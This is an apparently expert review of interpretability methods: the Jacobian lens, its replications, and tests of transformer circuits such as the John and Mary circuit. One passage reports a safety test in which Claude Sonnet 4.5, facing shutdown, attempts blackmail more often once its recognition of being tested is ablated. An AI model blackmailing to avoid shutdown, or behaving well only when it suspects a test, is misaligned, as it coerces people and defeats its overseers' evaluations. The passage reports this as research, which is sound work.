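The averaging matters because the derivative on a single passage mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with the particular use that passage makes of the concept. Averaging over many passages should leave mostly the general readiness. Later positions count because a model may hold a concept several words before mentioning it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the average mathematically and breaks it down into short-range predictions about a few concepts.

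The two-dimensional example from the logit lens shows what a derivative can and can't correct. A middle layer represented "Paris" as (0, 1), which is the unembedding vector for "Rome". If a later layer swaps the two coordinates, the Jacobian swaps them too, and the lens correctly reads "Paris". But if the later layer adds the constant (1, −1) whatever the input, the Jacobian is the identity, because adding a constant doesn't affect the derivative. The Jacobian lens then reads "Rome", as the logit lens does, though a tuned lens could learn the constant.

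Fitting the matrix takes one backward pass for each dimension of the residual stream, though each pass covers every layer. A model with a 4,096-dimensional stream needs 4,096 passes per passage of text, so it makes sense to share fitted lenses.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

The lens's matrix consists of derivatives, which describe the effects of tiny changes, averaged over other texts. The effect on the prompt at hand may differ, so the lens's output is not causal evidence by itself. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested the lens by intervening.

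Each token in the vocabulary has a lens vector, the direction at a given layer that on average pushes the model towards saying that token. Their main intervention exchanges two of these. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors, and V⁺ its pseudoinverse, which works out how much of each vector the activation contains:

c = V⁺h

h(new) = h + V(c with its two entries exchanged − c)

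The pseudoinverse is needed because lens vectors overlap. Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 0). Simple dot products give 3 for "spider" and 1.8 for "ant", as though both were present. The pseudoinverse gives the correct coefficients, 3 and 0, because the activation is three times the spider vector. The swap changes the activation to three times the ant vector, (1.8, 2.4). In a real model, the swap leaves the part of the activation outside the plane of those two vectors unchanged.

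For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the model's internal representation of "spider" for that of another animal, the model answered 6 instead of 8. They repeated this on 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, each time swapping in a random alternative from the same category. The answer that fitted the new intermediate ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

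These swaps may have worked simply by replacing the answer, since the spider vector might contain a bit of "8" and the ant vector a bit of "6". To check, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly at different depths. Swapping the intermediates took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model was using the concept of a spider before it had worked out the number of legs.

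They also tested whether one swap could change the answers to many kinds of question. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 question templates, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected, particularly number words. The model may do small-number arithmetic in some other format, or the lens may have the wrong directions for numbers, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

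Another test used directions computed without the lens. For each intermediate, the researchers averaged the activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the intermediates. They then split the resulting direction into a part built from at most 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part held only 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, against 28% for the remainder. When they held the lens part at its original value, swapping the remainder changed the answer in 6% of trials. This is stronger evidence than the spider example, because the concept's direction was defined independently of the lens and most of its effect still came from the part built from lens vectors.

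### Words that appear but do nothing

One experiment in the paper shows why reading the lens isn't enough to tell which tasks depend on a concept. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks involving passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often across tasks. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it (García Márquez became Victor Hugo). When the model only had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish.

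The lens showed "Spanish" in every case, but the swap showed that the word made no difference in some tasks. Without the swap, a reader could reasonably have concluded that the model was using the word every time. The experiment covered just eight passages, but one clear case is enough to show that the lens can display a word the model isn't using for the task at hand.

In the broader ablation experiments, the researchers found the ten most active lens vectors at every token and removed the activation's component along each, over a band of layers. They excluded the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop the model from giving its answer. Accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero at the heaviest setting. Scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Performance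 on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

Removing ten directions from every token might damage any model, so the researchers also removed random directions as a control. Later replications show that this comparison matters a great deal.

The hardest ablation to interpret comes from a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant, learns that it will be shut down, and has material it could use to blackmail the executive responsible. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading. After the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

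Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the good behaviour. But the model reasons in writing before it acts, and the ablation may have worked by stopping it from writing words like "test", which would change what it wrote afterwards. Banning those words from the output without changing the activations would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Scoring one lens against another

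Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lens against two others. They assembled six sets of prompts for which they knew the hidden intermediate, and counted how often each lens ranked it near the top at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and word associations but substantial on multilingual prompts, order of operations, poetry and typing errors. The tuned lens came last. It tended to show the final answer from early on, which its training rewards, and this pushed the intermediate steps down its ranking.

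The researchers then compared the lenses by intervening on their directions. On the two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's direction also changed the answer more often in all three Claude models. Barez and colleagues write that usefulness for intervention is "largely absent" from the logit and tuned lenses, which is an overstatement if their directions have about half the effect.

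The ranking reverses when the lenses are used to predict the next token. The tuned lens does best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens does worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues call this "a feature rather than a defect", since they built the lens to find concepts that the model represents but may not be about to output. They also found that nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in early layers comes from its constant term, which doesn't depend on the input.

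The researchers list several limits. The lens can only name concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It lists words without showing how they relate. Some readouts make no sense, and the researchers haven't measured how often this happens. In roughly the first third of the layers the output is mostly noise, and they don't know whether those layers contain no such concepts or the lens can't read them. They also don't know how well the findings carry over to smaller models, which are the ones most people outside large companies can run.

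### What Anthropic released

The README of Anthropic's *jacobian lens* repository explains how to fit a lens, apply it to a prompt and draw an interactive chart of the results. It says about 100 passages are enough to fit a usable lens, and describes the code as "Not maintained and not accepting contributions". The `data/` folder holds the prompts from the paper's experiments and lens evaluations.

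The README gives no instructions for steering, swapping or ablating. The paper describes the release as an implementation of "training and inference", and Anthropic calls it the "core methods". Both descriptions are consistent with a package that only reads activations and doesn't change them. The source files might still contain an intervention function that the README leaves out. A user who relies on the README gets the questions about spiders and champagne but has to write the code for the swap from the formula in the paper.

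That isn't much work, and two other projects have done it. *Jacobian Lens Playground* is a third-party website where users chat with a model, look at the lens's readout, and then steer the next reply or swap two words using the paper's operation. *JLence* is an independent version for Apple computers, which its developer wrote from a description of the method.

| | *jacobian lens* README | *Jacobian Lens Playground* | *JLence* |
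|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a lens | Yes | Yes, with a separate script | Yes |
| Read words at each layer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swap two words | No instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Ablate active directions | No instructions | No instructions | Yes, with a random control |

Anthropic released the reading tool and the test prompts together but described most of the intervention procedure only in the paper. This differs from removing tests from a mature library. Many projects don't release their test prompts at all. *The Jacobian lens*, which documents a lens for the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B, keeps copies of the evaluation sets next to its fitting script, which was possible only because Anthropic had published them.

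Even so, the code is easiest to use for reading. *J-Space* (2026), a clear walk-through of the method, applies a ready-made lens from Neuronpedia to a four-billion-parameter Gemma model. Given a prompt about the animal that spins webs, the lens ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens shows anything similar. The article explains that a researcher has to intervene as well as read, but its Gemma example includes only the readout, and it relies on published results on Claude for the intervention.

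### Four mistakes without a symptom

People who write their own version of the lens also have to match a set of conventions that the formula doesn't settle. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* provides lenses for 24 checkpoints of one model, along with a frank account of the four things its author got wrong:

1. "Layer l" means the residual stream as it leaves block l. Recording it on the way in gives the lens for the layer before.
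2. The derivative's target is the second-to-last layer, although the formula says "final". Gurnee and colleagues found that including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.
3. The first four positions and the last one don't count towards the average.
4. The average runs over positions within each passage first, then over passages, so that long passages don't dominate.

Every wrong version gave plausible numbers, and the author discovered the errors only by comparing the results with a published lens. Even then, an error could be hard to recognise. The lens for the neighbouring layer matched the published one with a cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 means the directions are identical), which is easy to mistake for sampling noise. Two Olmo lenses that the author fitted correctly, on separate sets of 25 passages, agreed only to 0.987. With all four conventions right, the code reproduced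 a published lens for Qwen3.5-4B to 0.9984.

The similarity score has a problem of its own. The author compared the final Olmo model with a copy whose weights were still random and got 0.509, which seems far too high for a network that has learned nothing. The reason is that the residual stream carries every activation straight through to the end, whatever the layers add. For any direction v,

Jᵀv = v + (J − I)ᵀv

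and the first term is the same in every model. Suppose one model's layers contribute a and another's contribute b, with v, a and b all the same length and at right angles to each other. The two results, v + a and v + b, then have a cosine of exactly 0.5, although the models have nothing in common but the pass-through. When the author subtracted v before comparing, the random model's score dropped to 0.008.

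This makes other people's checks look weaker. In *jspace-lenses*, Festyve describes an independent implementation as validated because its lens for the tiny model Pythia-70m matches Neuronpedia's with a cosine between 0.66 and 0.98, depending on the layer. A lens with an off-by-one error could score within that range. The low values may instead come from noise, since according to *olmo-3-7b-jlens*, estimates for shallow layers can remain noisy even after 1,000 passages. The comparison can't distinguish between the two.

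Some of these choices can also legitimately vary. The Qwen3.5-0.8B lens uses the final layer as its target, while another *jacobian lens* folder on Hugging Face contains lenses fitted with the target layer set by hand. Two correct files can therefore differ, so anyone comparing them needs to know their settings first.

### Losing to the logit lens on GPT-2

A replication on GPT-2 Small began with two careful checks. With the identity matrix in place of the Jacobian, the output matched the logit lens exactly. The derivatives also matched the effects of real small changes to the activations, to within about one part in a million. (A check of this kind can't catch the Olmo author's mistakes, because each derivative can be correct while linking the wrong two layers.)

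The Jacobian lens then did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, judged by how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next-token prediction over 60 prompts. In the early layers, the Jacobian lens typically ranked that prediction thousands of places down. Fitting on five times as much text made no real difference. Leaving out more of each passage's opening tokens helped a great deal but not enough. On GPT-2 Medium, the Jacobian lens did better at one layer out of 23, with a median rank of about 220 for both lenses.

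This mostly doesn't count against the paper, because Gurnee and colleagues report the same ranking on Claude. A lens that shows "spider" when the next token is "8" is working as they designed it, but it counts as a failure under next-token recovery. Testing their claim requires questions that have a known hidden step and that GPT-2 can answer, which probably rules out many of the ones written for Claude.

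The replication's second measure, which tests predictions of upcoming tokens, is harder to dismiss. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on each of the next five tokens, even though the Jacobian averages over later positions, which might be expected to help. Still, most upcoming tokens are ordinary words such as "the", and the paper's claim is about concepts that the model may never output. I take this result as a reason to doubt the lens on GPT-2 until somebody runs the evaluations with hidden intermediates.

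*JLence* suggests that model size matters even for next-token recovery. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the logit lens equalled or beat the Jacobian lens in the middle layers. On the version with 7 billion parameters, the Jacobian lens's top word at layer 19 matched the model's prediction 10.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens.

Another experiment on GPT-2 Medium looked for the cause of the poor scores. A few directions in the Jacobian J had about ten times the gain of the direct residual path, and they gave too much weight to punctuation and grammar. Replacing J with J + λI, where λ is a number the user chooses, improved next-token agreement at every layer. At layer 12, agreement reached 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens.

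Some of that improvement is almost automatic. As λ grows, λI dominates J, and since the final normalisation removes overall scale, the result approaches the logit lens. A lens that did worse than the logit lens will therefore tend to improve. The adjusted lens doing better than the logit lens at layer 12 is more interesting, because it means the Jacobian was contributing something. However, a user who picks λ by next-token agreement is tuning the lens for a goal its inventors reject. The experiment didn't test whether the adjusted lens finds more hidden intermediates, and some of its samples had only 32 items.

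### Replications on larger models

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper. One of them, TransformerLens creator Neel Nanda, worked from an advance draft with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to replicate several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted the lens on only 25 passages. A coding agent with access to the paper did most of the job well, but Nanda strongly recommends checking such a lens with the paper's own evaluations, reading some of the individual results, and adjusting the questions so that the model can answer them without writing out its reasoning.

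Nanda found the swaps on hidden intermediates the most convincing part of the paper. But he reported that on some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate. This would be expected if the model had a general sense of "Frenchness" that fed both "France" and "Paris", with no real second step. On Claude, the difference in timing counts against this explanation, but a researcher using another model would have to repeat the comparison.

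The replication in *JLence* is more mixed. Its developer tested models of up to nine billion parameters and reports that five of six headline findings held up, though one of the five consists of anecdotes about what models say they want. The France-to-China swap worked on every model tested. As a control, the developer ran the same swap on a question about Germany, whose answer should not have changed. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer stayed the same, but the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model gave Beijing as the capital of Germany. In Gemma, the swap seems to have been closer to replacing "European country" with "China".

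The claim that removing lens directions harms reasoning but spares routine abilities failed to replicate. On Gemma, removing 40 lens-derived directions cut the reasoning score by 35.6%, and removing 40 random directions cut it by 31.8%. Without the random control, the 35.6% drop would have looked like a successful replication. Removing the random directions also did more damage to routine abilities (42.9%) than removing the lens directions (17.4%). The Spanish-to-French swap failed in a similar way, because the model started continuing the passage in French.

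This ablation used 40 directions fixed in advance, whereas Gurnee and colleagues chose the most active vectors afresh at each token. The developer also tried a version closer to theirs on the two Qwen models, and again the random control did as much damage or more. Selectivity may appear only in larger models, as the developer suspects, but the results would look the same if it depended on details of the method or on something particular to Claude.

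Two later studies found effects that random or unrelated directions did not produce. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the lens directions carry information about who did what to whom in a sentence. It removed the ten most relevant directions in Gemma-3-27B-IT at the word naming one of the participants. The model's margin for assigning the roles correctly shrank by 28% with Neuronpedia's ready-made lens and by 33% with a lens from a separate release. Both reductions were well above the matched random controls and the 5% threshold set beforehand. A downloaded lens can support this kind of test when its users add the intervention themselves.

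*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested whether removing a word's lens direction changes a model's answer. Removing the direction for the concept in the prompt changed a Qwen model's answer 28% of the time. As a control, the paper also removed the direction for an unrelated word, which never changed the answer in any of three models. The concept's direction clearly matters, but a researcher who removed one lens vector, saw no change and concluded that the concept was irrelevant would often be wrong.

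### Better for finding hypotheses than confirming them

Overall, Nanda judges the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses about a model but less useful for confirming them. Many concepts have no single token, and for those that do, averaging over ordinary text gives only a rough direction. That may be good enough for reading, but the error matters more for interventions, because removing a rough direction removes only part of the concept, and pushing harder to compensate also amplifies the error.

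Nanda's group used the lens to form a hypothesis, then tested it by steering. In the lens's output on Qwen, they noticed Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse that at first looks like prose. This suggested that the model was working out what kind of text it was reading. When they steered the model away from those tokens, it became worse at interpreting such sentences. Nanda calls the result preliminary because steering can also harm a model in ways unrelated to the concept.

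Some uses of a lens don't require a confirmed mechanism. The tuned lens, for example, can detect prompt injections. In *jspace lenses*, solarkyle used lens readouts to predict when a model would get a trivia question wrong. A classifier trained on one Gemma model also worked on others, scoring 0.74 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In another test, a user tried to detect when a Qwen model was silently following hints, using a ready-made lens and a success margin set in advance. The lens scored 0.746 on new examples, and a method that only weighted the words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the required margin.

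## Tests of circuits and the packages that include them

Claiming that a circuit explains a behaviour goes further than reporting a lens readout, because it implies that the rest of the model hardly matters to that behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made such a claim about GPT-2 Small and proposed three criteria for judging it. The code for two of the criteria stayed in the research repository. Later packages include circuit tests, but the scores depend heavily on settings that are easy to overlook.

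### A circuit of 26 attention heads

The behaviour studied is the John and Mary task. A typical prompt begins with Mary and John visiting a shop and ends with "John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Across 100,000 prompts made from 15 templates, GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

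Wang and colleagues trace the answer to three steps. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Other heads use this to steer the attention of later heads away from "John". The name mover heads then copy the remaining name. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, and each is included only at particular positions in the sentence.

To see what the circuit can do alone, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over a set of similar sentences, and left the MLPs unchanged. They first averaged over sentences from the task, and found that removing the heads that detect the repeated name made little difference, because the average still carried the information that a name was repeated, though not which one. They therefore switched to sentences with three different names, which they call the ABC distribution. They also averaged within each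 template, so that each position kept its grammatical role.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C is intact, and F(M) the figure for the full model. Faithfulness requires the two to be close:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. If a model has two separate routes to the answer and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them would score perfectly on faithfulness. GPT-2 Small has this kind of redundancy. When researchers knocked out all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

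Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. The researcher removes the same set of nodes K from the circuit and from the model, and compares what is left:

incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This should be small for every K inside the circuit. In the two-route example, removing the circuit's only route leaves it empty, but the model still answers correctly using the other route.

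A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small scores, so the circuit passed those versions of the test. It failed the hardest version, a greedy search that added one node at a time to make the score as bad as possible. The search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the gap between a working circuit and one that does nothing.

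Minimality requires every node v to be useful. For each one, there should be some set K such that removing v as well makes a difference:

minimality(v, K) = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Without the set K, a backup head could hide the role of v. Every node in the circuit scored at least 1% of F(M), which is a low bar. The researchers had to choose K carefully by hand for some heads, so this test is hard to turn into a general function.

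"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, but random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete. A library that measured only faithfulness would have ranked the less complete circuit higher.

### Path patching

The researchers found much of the circuit with a technique they introduced, path patching. Unlike ordinary activation patching, it changes a head's output only for a chosen receiver, which can be the logits or the input to another head. The steps are:

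1. Run the model on a task sentence and on the matching ABC sentence, and store the heads' outputs from both.
2. Run the task sentence again, giving one head its ABC output and holding the other heads at their original outputs. Record what reaches the receiver.
3. Run the task sentence once more with the recorded input at the receiver. Let everything after it run normally, and measure the logit difference.

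Keeping the other heads' outputs fixed stops the change from reaching the receiver through those heads, though it can still pass through MLPs. When the receiver is the logits, the method resembles direct logit attribution, except that it includes the paths through MLPs.

Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which turned out to be the name movers, caused a large drop in the logit difference, and two others caused a large increase. The researchers then worked backwards through the model, making the name movers the receiver and finding the four heads that steer their attention. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the technique into a general way to state and test claims that a behaviour depends only on certain paths.

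### Causal scrubbing

A circuit diagram usually comes with an explanation of what each part computes, and the three criteria do not test that explanation directly. In 2022 the non-profit Redwood Research, where most of the circuit's discoverers worked, published *Causal Scrubbing*, a method that does. The researcher writes down a simple computation that the model supposedly performs and matches each step to a part of the model. The algorithm then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should not matter.

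Suppose a model receives three numbers, and a researcher hypothesizes that part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and part D checks whether at least one of them does. The hypothesis treats the third number as irrelevant. If it is correct, then on the input (5, 6, 7) the researcher should be able to replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4) without hurting the model's performance, because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. If A instead checks whether the number exceeds 6, the swap changes A's output and may hurt performance, which counts against the hypothesis.

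The algorithm works back from the output towards the input, making as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows. It swaps in activations from real inputs because a typical claim is that a component carries no information relevant to the task, which is weaker than saying that the model could do without it. Setting the component to zero or to an average tests something closer to the stronger claim, and can also put the model in a state it never normally reaches.

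A vague hypothesis will get a good result while explaining little, because it permits few swaps and so preserves the model's performance. Redwood Research also acknowledges that the test cannot rule out every wrong hypothesis, since it checks only whether a part of the model treats the right inputs as equivalent.

Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, later tested it with causal scrubbing. With all MLPs allowed on every path, the scrubbed model kept 50% of the original logit difference, compared with 87% in the paper's faithfulness test. In a stricter version that preserved only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, it kept 22%. The 50% is an average over 100 samples with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points, so its standard error is about 6 points, and the drop from 87% is too large to be noise.

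Variengien suggests two reasons for the drop. Swapping in activations from other sentences does more damage here than averaging, and causal scrubbing tests particular paths, whereas the paper's test kept whole nodes. Variengien concluded that the explanation was not as good as it had seemed from the 87% figure, but that the result was not low enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's main claims.

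### Where the code went

The README of *Easy Transformer* calls the study's separate codebase a "one-time code drop" and recommends TransformerLens for this kind of research. Two of the codebase's notebooks, `completeness.py` and `minimality.py`, contain the functions for the completeness and minimality criteria.

TransformerLens packaged the more general technique, activation patching, in a module with one generic function and a range of specialised ones, as described in its documentation page *transformer_lens.patching*. The generic function takes tokens for a corrupted run and stored activations from a clean one, so it restores a behaviour unless the user swaps the two runs. The project's tests covered 47% of the module in July 2025, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025).

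A TransformerLens demonstration notebook repeats some of the study's experiments, but the library has no function for testing completeness or minimality. Those tests were never in the package, so they were not removed as the library matured. TransformerLens never included causal scrubbing either. Redwood Research described the algorithm in pseudocode, but each user would still have to write the hypothesis as a graph. The algorithm can also require too much computation, because the number of paths through a transformer grows exponentially with its number of layers.

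Researchers also developed other circuit methods outside the TransformerLens library. For example, edge attribution patching uses a model's gradients to estimate the effects of patching each of its connections, all at once. In *Edge Attribution Patching*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) built their code on TransformerLens and said they might eventually merge it into the library.

### One circuit, two scores

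The 87% figure compares the circuit with the full model but not with a model that has lost everything. If the ablated model still had a logit difference of 3, then 3.10 would be a poor result. Many researchers therefore subtract that floor. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the formula

score = (circuit − fully ablated) ÷ (full model − fully ablated)

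where each term is the average logit difference. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5. With one kind of ablation, the fully ablated model scores 0.5 and the circuit 3.1:

(3.1 − 0.5) ÷ (3.5 − 0.5) = 2.6 ÷ 3.0 = 0.87

A harsher kind of ablation might push the fully ablated model to −1.5, so that it favours the wrong name, and the circuit down to 2.0:

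(2.0 + 1.5) ÷ (3.5 + 1.5) = 3.5 ÷ 5.0 = 0.70

The model and the circuit are the same in both cases. Without the floor, the percentages would be 89% and 57%, so the formula narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The floor can also inflate a circuit's score. If the harsher ablation had left the circuit at 3.1, its score would have risen to 0.92, but only because the fully ablated model had become worse.

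### How the choices move the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much such choices matter in practice. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then varied the method on the John and Mary circuit, using its percentage of the full model's logit difference as the score:

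| Choice | Original study | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the model | Nodes | Edges | Much higher |
| Replacement value | Average over ABC sentences | Activation from a single ABC sentence | Lower |
| Token positions | Specific positions | All positions | Lower |
| Sentences in the average | About seven per template | More | Higher |
| Order of calculation | Average first, then take the percentage | Take percentages first, then average | Much higher |

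A node is a component such as an attention head, and an edge is the connection from one component to another. *How To Do Patching Fast*, which announced the software from this work, explains that patching a node affects everything downstream of it, while patching an edge affects only the receiving component and whatever depends on it. The original researchers described their circuit as a set of edges but tested its nodes. When Miller and colleagues tested the edges at the specified positions, which is closest to the original claim, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This also makes one of Variengien's explanations less certain, since testing edges instead of nodes raised the score here.

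The choice in the last row of the table, whether to average before or after taking percentages, can greatly change the score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 ÷ 2.05, or 85%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 500%, which average to about 288%. In the real data, some individual sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

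An experiment by Miller and colleagues shows why no setting is simply correct. They used a tiny transformer whose workings they knew, because it had been compiled from a program that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Swapping in the activation from another input therefore changes nothing, so by this test the edge doesn't belong in the circuit, but setting the activation to zero destroys the position information, so by that test it does.

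An earlier comparison of methods for finding circuits used the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer, but the methods relied on activations from other inputs, so they appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit defined by the same kind of ablation as the methods, all three recovered it perfectly. The right ablation also depends on the researcher's aim in the John and Mary task. Zero ablation suits someone who wants to include the mechanism that decides to output a name at all, and mean ablation suits someone who takes that decision for granted.

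The researchers released their code as a library, AutoCircuit, which works with TransformerLens models. It includes edge patching, several algorithms for finding circuits, and a choice of zero, mean or resample ablation (replacing an activation with one from another input). The library covers much of circuit testing and makes the main choices visible, but a user who runs it with one setting still gets only one of several possible scores.

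### Circuits that change with the data

The tests above take a circuit as given. Researchers now often find circuits automatically, by scoring every edge over a set of prompts and keeping the highest-scoring ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested whether this search consistently finds the same circuit. The researchers drew 100 datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and ran the search on each.

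They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 edges each would score about that if they shared 72 edges. They tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Software settings made an even larger difference. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to name a year later than a given one, two settings of the same method produced circuits with 28 and 10 edges, only three of which were shared (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet their error rates, the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differed from the model's, were 0.19 and 0.20, so the error rate alone would have given a researcher no reason to prefer either circuit. Méloux and colleagues ran most of their experiments with the default settings of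 an existing package, EAP-IG, as most users probably would.

Some of this instability comes from the search method. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) changed how the method weights gradients. The resulting circuits overlapped at least as much across samples as before and were similarly faithful. The paper also explains the extreme scores on single sentences. For one sentence, the distance from a perfect score was 0.267 with a 31-edge circuit and about 80 with a larger one. Extreme scores usually occur where the full model barely prefers the right answer, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. The actual gap between circuit and model tends to be smaller on those sentences.

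That removes much of the worry about scores in the tens of thousands of percent. It may not explain all of the ordinary variation, since Miller and colleagues found that scores for even the middle half of the sentences spanned as much as 50 percentage points.

Changes in prompt wording are a harder problem. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each sentence in a test of subject–verb agreement on GPT-2 Small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase any task in endless ways.

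Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.799 after paraphrasing. This seems to be the opposite result, but the two may be compatible, because they didn't paraphrase the subject–verb task and they averaged scores over whole datasets, which could hide differences between templates.

Two circuits with different edges may also do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) divided inputs into bands and found that circuits from one band were no more accurate on that band than on others, which held for EAP-IG at every circuit size. The paper also compared search methods. When EAP-IG was held to the circuit size chosen by ACDC, a slower method, its circuits kept only 2–15% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models, while ACDC's kept 79–99%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to do comparably well, so a package that fixes the size of the circuit can make one method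 look useless.

A circuit's score also depends on the test prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for John and Mary circuits on sentences with the names in one order ("ABBA" or "BABA") and tested them on both. The circuit found on ABBA sentences scored −0.12 on ABBA and 0.20 on BABA. The circuit found on BABA sentences also scored higher on BABA (0.12) than on ABBA (−0.25). Miller and colleagues had already found that the original hand-made circuit did better on BABA, so testing on only one order would bias the score in a predictable direction.

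### pyvene

Some interventions have moved from research code into reusable libraries. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is a library built around them. The user writes a configuration that specifies where and how to intervene in a PyTorch model, and can share the altered model with others.

One of the paper's demonstrations concerns causal abstraction, which tests whether a model follows a proposed algorithm. Suppose a researcher claims that a certain activation records whether to carry a 1 when adding. For 12 + 9, the model should carry and answer 21. The researcher replaces the activation with the one from 15 + 2, which has no carry. If the claim is right, the model should now answer 11, because the units digit is still 1 but the tens digit no longer gains the carry. This prediction is much more specific than "the answer will get worse", so confirming it is better evidence for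 the claim.

pyvene can make such a swap, but the user has to supply the algorithm, the pairs of inputs and the standard for success, configure the intervention, and judge the result. Interventions can also have trainable parameters, which are used to find the part of an activation that best fits the claim. This is useful when the information doesn't line up with single neurons, but it can mislead in the same way as subspace patching. Testing the trained intervention on new inputs is a sensible minimum, though it would not rule out that problem.

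### circuit-tracer

The *circuit-tracer* library builds a graph of how a model reached one prediction. Its nodes are mostly features from transcoders, networks that approximate a model's MLPs using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe a workflow for the library in which the user computes the graph, prunes and labels it, and then intervenes on its features to check the interpretation.

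The package includes a function for intervening on features. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the paper's example sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to a value of 5 at one token. The function returns the model's new logits and the new activations of the other features, so a user can check the intermediate steps of a proposed chain as well as its output. If the graph has an arrow from a "Michael Jordan" feature to a "basketball" feature, turning down the first feature should weaken the second and lower the logit for "basketball".

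This check does not run by default. The function that computes the graph does not intervene on any feature, so the user has to call the check separately and choose the feature, the position and the new value. A large value could disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the graph. The library has three ways of carrying an intervention forward through the model and uses iterative patching unless the user picks another.

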